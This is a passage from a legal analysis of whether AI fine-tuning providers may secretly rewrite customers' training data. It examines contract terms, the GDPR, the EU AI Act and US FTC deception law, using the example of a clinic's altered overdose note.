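None of these terms expressly permits or forbids safety rewriting. OpenAI could argue that rewriting harmful examples prevents abuse, or that it is part of providing a safe service. Either argument is reasonable for an attacker's file but much weaker for an honest customer's data, especially since OpenAI could reject the job instead.

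OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, let the company modify the custom versions of ChatGPT that users share and the images they post publicly, but contain no such permission for fine-tuning files. A customer could argue that OpenAI would have included that permission if it had wanted it.

US government customers may have a stronger case. A version of OpenAI's agreement for these customers limits training on their content to fine-tuning and similar work "solely for the benefit and use of Customer". A provider that rewrites data to protect the public would struggle to show that it did so solely for the customer's benefit.

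Under its service terms of May 2026, when AWS reasonably believes that content breaks the law or its terms, it notifies the customer and can remove or block the content if the customer hasn't done so within two business days. In some cases, such as when content is illegal, AWS can act immediately, but it must promptly tell the customer if it has removed anything, unless the law forbids this. The procedure doesn't cover rewriting, but it would be odd if AWS could secretly reword an example when it would have to tell the customer about deleting it.

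Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* looks more useful, because it promises to protect all customer data against accidental or unlawful alteration. But the promise appears among measures such as encryption and backups, which protect data from intruders and accidents, and Google could argue that a deliberate safety step is neither accidental nor unlawful. Google must report a "Data Incident" only if there has been a breach of its security. The promise may also not cover a preview feature, since Google Cloud's terms of December 2025 generally exclude previews from its data processing commitments.

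A provider could also leave the uploaded file intact and rewrite only the copy it uses for training. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that OpenAI keeps fine-tuning files until the customer deletes them. A customer who downloaded such a file and found it unchanged still couldn't tell whether the model was trained on the same text.

### What a customer could claim

In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI guaranteed that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation describes training on the customer's examples and the provider trains on something else, the customer could claim a breach. The provider would probably reply that a few changed examples aren't material. In the forum's case, whether they were material would depend on whether they made the model worse at recognising threats.

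Any compensation might be small, because the same agreement generally capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. A forum that had paid $400 could recover no more than that, even if it had spent weeks looking for the fault. The cap didn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the forum could argue that secret rewriting was the latter. AWS has a similar cap and also excludes liability for the value of the customer's content.

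Contracts may also affect how customers look for evidence. OpenAI's 2025 agreement banned attempts to discover the underlying components of its systems. Customers who plant marker phrases are testing what happened to their own data, so they probably aren't breaking that rule, but the wording is open to dispute. AWS explicitly allows customers to test its services, but if they publish the results, they must include enough information for others to repeat the test.

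A customer with enough bargaining power could avoid most of this uncertainty with one clause: "The provider will not change, remove or add training examples without telling the customer which ones and how."

### The GDPR and the customer's instructions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. An organisation that decides why and how to use such data is a controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. In fine-tuning, the customer is usually the controller and the provider is its processor.

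Article 28 of the GDPR allows a processor to handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. The GDPR's definition of processing includes "adaptation or alteration", so a processor needs an instruction to rewrite a note about a patient, just as it does to store one.

Providers define these instructions broadly. OpenAI's data processing addendum counts the whole contract and the settings the customer chooses as the customer's instructions. Google Cloud's definition includes securing and monitoring its services. A provider could therefore claim that the customer authorised rewriting by accepting the terms. It could also cite guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The guidance lets processors choose practical details such as software and security measures.

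Rewriting seems to go well beyond such details, because it changes the information about people in the data and what the model learns. A customer who doesn't know about the rewriting can hardly have instructed the provider to do it. This is an inference from the purpose of Article 28, which doesn't specify how detailed an instruction must be.

If a processor goes beyond its instructions and decides why and how to use personal data, it counts as a controller for that use under Article 28 of the GDPR. The provider would then need its own legal basis for the rewriting and would normally have to tell the people whose data it is about it.

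The simplest solution is for the provider to ask the customer for permission. OpenAI's addendum treats settings as instructions, so a setting that lets the customer choose rewriting would also document that permission. Rewriting could help a customer comply with the GDPR, for example by removing names and addresses that the model doesn't need.

### A clinical note with a changed fact

Suppose a clinic in Ireland trains a model to identify patients who need emergency care. One note reads, "Ms K took a whole packet of paracetamol last night after an argument. Feels fine now." The clinic has labelled it "emergency" because an overdose can be dangerous even if the patient feels well at first. The provider's rewriter, instructed to remove details of self-harm, changes the first sentence to "Ms K took paracetamol for a headache last night" but leaves the label unchanged.

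The provider has now created a false statement about Ms K's health. If the clinic never authorised rewriting, the provider has probably broken Article 28. It would also need to meet Article 9's stricter rules for health data. A legitimate interest in producing safe models might justify processing ordinary personal data, but not health data. None of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent or providing health care, clearly fits secret rewriting by a software company.

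Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, "having regard to the purposes" of the processing. The purpose here is to teach a model to recognise emergencies, and the rewrite changes the fact that makes this case an emergency. The provider could reply that Ms K's real medical record is unchanged and that no doctor will treat her on the basis of a training example, but neither point addresses that purpose. The model might also memorise the false statement and repeat it, although that is less likely if the note appears only once.

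Article 5 also requires "integrity and confidentiality", which includes protection against unauthorised or unlawful processing and against accidental loss, destruction or damage. If the rewriting was unauthorised, the clinic could argue that the provider failed to protect the note from the provider's own software.

It is less clear whether the provider would have to report a personal data breach. The GDPR defines one as a breach of security that leads to harms such as the unlawful alteration of personal data. Nobody broke into the provider's systems and the rewriter worked as intended, but a breach can also come from inside a company, for example when an employee changes records without permission. If this was a breach, the provider would have to tell the clinic without undue delay. The clinic would then generally have 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put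 anyone at risk.

The clinic can't properly carry out some of its duties if it doesn't know about the rewrite. As controller, it must be able to show that its processing is accurate and lawful. If Ms K asked for a copy of her data, the clinic would send her the original note and miss the false version. She has a right to have that version corrected, but neither she nor the clinic would know to ask for it.

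An audit might not reveal the rewrite either. Article 28 requires processors to allow audits and to give controllers the information they need to check compliance. OpenAI allows one audit a year at the customer's expense, but where the law permits, it may provide a summary of its own audit reports instead. A summary of general security controls probably wouldn't include one changed sentence about paracetamol.

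Breaking the rules on instructions can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the basic principles and the rules on health data, the limits are €20 million or 4%. If the rewrite harmed Ms K, she could claim compensation, including from a processor that ignored its instructions. She would have to show that the changed note caused the harm, which would be difficult if it was one of thousands of training examples.

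If the clinic had removed everything that could identify Ms K from the note before uploading it, the GDPR would no longer apply to the note, but the model would still learn to treat an ordinary dose for a headache as an emergency.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act lists most high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. AI safety components in certain products, such as gas boilers, also count as high-risk. The clinic's tool would probably be high-risk, but the forum's threat classifier and the heating company's support chatbot probably would not.

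Under the Act, a "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. In this example, the clinic is the provider and the fine-tuning company is its supplier. The clinic is therefore responsible for the training data, even though the fine-tuning company made the final version.

Article 10 requires that data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for its purpose. The clinic must manage how it collects and prepares the data, including labelling and cleaning, and look for biases and gaps. Annex IV requires the clinic's technical documentation to describe, where relevant, the data's origin, how the clinic selected and labelled it, and how it was cleaned. Neither text mentions safety rewriting, but a full account of data preparation would probably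 have to include it.

Suppose the clinic uploads 4,000 notes, of which 160 describe overdoses, and the rewriter turns 120 of those into ordinary doses. The clinic's documentation might be wrong in several places:

| Subject | What the clinic writes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Our nurses wrote all 4,000 notes | A language model rewrote 120 of them |
| Preparation | We corrected spelling and removed duplicates | The supplier also changed medical facts |
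| Labels | Two doctors checked every label against its note | The doctors never saw 120 of the final notes |
| Coverage | 4% of the notes describe overdoses | 1% of the notes used for training do |

The clinic would have written this documentation in good faith. It must keep it for ten years and show it to regulators on request. Giving a regulator incorrect information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover. Regulators have to consider whether a mistake was intentional or negligent, which should help a clinic whose supplier didn't tell it about the rewriting. They might still ask why the clinic never checked what the supplier did to its data.

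Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, services or components to make a written agreement. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply with the Act. A list of rewritten examples seems to be that kind of information, although Article 25 doesn't specifically require one. The Act also protects trade secrets, so the supplier could probably withhold its detection rules.

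The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

Customers who are training models now may still need good records. If the clinic trains a model with OpenAI just before the company's fine-tuning service ends in January 2027, and launches its tool that December, it will have to document a training run from almost 11 months earlier. Before the service closes, the clinic should ask for a record of any changes to its data.

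Another part of the Act already requires companies that supply general-purpose models to give businesses that build on those models information about the training data, including its type, source and curation. This clearly covers the base model, but it is uncertain whether it also covers changes to one customer's fine-tuning data.

### Deception under US law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Under its longstanding policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that harm.

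In *AI (and other) Companies*, a blog post of 13 February 2024, the FTC warned businesses against quietly changing their terms so that they could use customers' data more freely, for example by sharing it with other companies or using it to train AI. It said that informing customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms or privacy policy might be unfair or deceptive. The agency cited earlier cases, including one from about two decades before in which it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, with changing its privacy policy without notice or consent so that it could share customers' data (Security Boulevard, *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data*, 2024).

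The post is a warning about enforcement rather than a binding rule, and it doesn't discuss rewriting. The closest parallel would be a provider that promised to train on customers' own examples, then added "we may modify training data" to its terms and applied the new term to files it already held. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024) concludes that updating a privacy policy alone may not give enough notice of some changes.

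A provider could also deceive customers without changing its terms. If it advertises a model trained "on your data" and secretly rewrites some of that data, it leaves out something many customers would want to know. The case for deception would be stronger if the rewriting made the model worse at its task, or if the provider denied it when asked. A provider could answer that it never promised to use the data verbatim, and that safety checks are a normal part of such services.

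The unfairness rule might suit these cases better, because a customer can't easily avoid harm from a change it doesn't know about. But the FTC would have to weigh that harm against the safety benefits, which can be large, and the provider would have to explain why it couldn't get the same benefits openly. The FTC has brought cases on behalf of small businesses as well as individuals, so it could protect the forum too.

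Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but many states have similar laws that let them sue. California's lets a business sue over unfair or fraudulent practices if it has lost money as a result. OpenAI's 2025 agreement applied California law to most customers outside Europe, but required arbitration for most disputes and barred class actions.

### No known rulings

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a provider's rewriting of customers' training data. The nearest US cases concern companies that used data without proper permission. In 2021, for example, the photo app Everalbum settled FTC allegations that it had misled users about facial recognition, and it had to delete models it had built with their photos. A fine-tuning customer would probably want the model corrected instead.

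A ruling may take a long time because a customer would first have to discover the rewriting and gather enough evidence to challenge it. If the case went to arbitration, the result might never become public.
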